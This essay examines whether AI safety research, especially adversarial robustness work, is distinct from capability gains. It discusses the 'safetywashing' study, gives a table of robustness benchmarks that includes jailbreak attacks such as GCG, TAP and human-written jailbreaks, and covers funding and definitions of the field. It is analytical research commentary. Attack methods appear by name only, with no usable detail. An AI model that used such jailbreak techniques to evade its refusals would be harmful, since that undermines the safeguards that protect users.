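Both the paper and the posts warn that work done in the name of safety can make AI more capable in general, which may create new dangers. Training a model on users' preferences is one example, since users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked researchers to report a method's effect on ordinary performance as well as on safety. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which Gilmer and colleagues had counted as harmful to security. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, the same drop is at least a sign that the method is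 not advancing general capabilities.

The essay *What just happened?* makes the broader complaint that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over a decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

### One researcher's view of robustness, 2019 to 2024

In a 2019 comment in *Distill*, Hendrycks and Gilmer called research on small perturbations mostly detached from security. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks, including those for robustness, measure anything besides general ability. They used the word "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

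Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. Find the single weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most, and use it as each model's capability score. For chat models, it accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety test, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

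A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Adversarial NLI | Statements people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
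| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with an ending found by gradient search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside prompts that people devised | −31.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another model rewrote | −42.8% |

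Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Adversarial NLI is an example of a test that came to measure something different. People wrote its sentences to fool the models of 2019, but once those sentences became a fixed test, later models scored higher largely because they were more capable overall.

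The negative figures for language models are weak evidence. With 26 chat models, a correlation of −31% could easily be due to chance. The three sets of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) also used attacks developed on other models, so they do not show how well a chat model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The result for pixel changes is firmer because it is based on 63 adversarially trained models.

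Hendrycks's stated positions are consistent. In 2019 he doubted that small perturbations resemble real attacks. In 2021 he defined robustness broadly enough to avoid that objection. He also gave a further reason to study it, which was that agents will exploit learned objectives. The 2024 question was whether a test separates safety from capability, which a test can do without resembling any real attack.

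Hendrycks's 2019 advice holds up less well by the 2024 standard. He had helped create ImageNet-A, the kind of harder test he wanted, but scores on it turned out to correlate almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy. Tests of robustness to small pixel changes, which he had wanted researchers to stop concentrating on, still measured something separate. This doesn't make ImageNet-A a mistake, but if more capable models handle such photographs better, safety researchers can leave the problem to others, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

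His view of what counts as a good reason had also changed. "Safetywashing" lists arguments for and against studying adversarial robustness under the heading "dubious". One of them is the 2021 agenda's main argument linking robustness to alignment, that learned objectives must withstand agents that optimize them. Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research and wanted to replace it with measurement. Their correlations support the narrower conclusion that verbal arguments poorly predict which tests track capability. None of the eight robustness tests had an agent train against a learned reward, so the results neither confirm nor refute the 2021 argument.

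### Money and the safety label

Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about advanced AI, had supplied the prizes for the backdoor contest and also supported Hendrycks through its AI fellowship. He acknowledged that fellowship in both the 2021 agenda and "X-Risk Analysis", along with a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, a general funder of science. Open Philanthropy also supported research on attacks with a small grant to the 2021 ICLR workshop.

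The case for such spending depends on which systems attackers or agents might exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* identifies flaws in the helper models that train or check other systems as the main concern. If the main system is aligned but outsiders can fool it, the danger may be smaller, especially if the system can fix the flaw by improving itself. A funder who accepts this reasoning should prefer work on reward models to work on spam filters, even if both use the same attacks.

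Researchers also have a financial reason to call their work safety research. Ren and colleagues listed grant applications, corporate publicity, and the habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety work among the sources of safetywashing. They did not measure how common each one is.

### The boundary in 2025

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition would put work on bias, invasion of privacy and human extinction in one field. They cited the 2021 agenda's emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks" as an example of a definition that prioritizes catastrophes.

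They took "long-tail" to mean roughly "catastrophic", which fits the motives Hendrycks later described better than it fits the text, because an odd stop sign is a long-tail event that might kill only the people in one car. The agenda also covers recommendation systems that harm their users' wellbeing, but it leaves privacy and fairness to others, though it strongly supports such work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave two main reasons for defining the field broadly. One is that small and large harms often have the same cause. Language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what is in their training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two to different fields. The other is that a field that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent will prevent more harm than one that first excludes some harms or methods. This second argument is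 nearly true by definition, but in practice people have to estimate what each project will prevent, and the estimates for rare catastrophes are the least reliable. A specialized field might do better if general rankings undervalued work on those catastrophes.

The philosophers also wanted to end the practical divisions between AI ethics and AI safety. They recommended that AI companies stop keeping separate teams for the two, that the same conferences accept both kinds of research, and that funders support safety projects not framed around catastrophe. By then Hendrycks, who had earlier only hinted at catastrophic risk, was discussing it openly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mazeika and Woodside.

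In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar recommendation by reviewing and counting published papers. They searched two databases in November 2023, added papers by following references, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Terms for attacks and defenses formed one of four vocabulary clusters, and only a few papers directly discussed existential risk. They argued that defining the field by existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and make people who doubt such risks resist safety measures in general.

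Their method favored this result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in work on noisy data. They acknowledged that they also used mostly peer-reviewed papers and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review is good evidence that journals and conferences publish a great deal of safety research on ordinary failures, but weak evidence about what motivates the people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

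Neither pair of authors questioned whether work on attackers belongs in AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini named adversarial robustness among the field's technical topics, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared research on attacks to cybersecurity's role in older kinds of technological safety. NIST and the US science agencies had kept the two subjects apart, but this dispute was over which harms should count.
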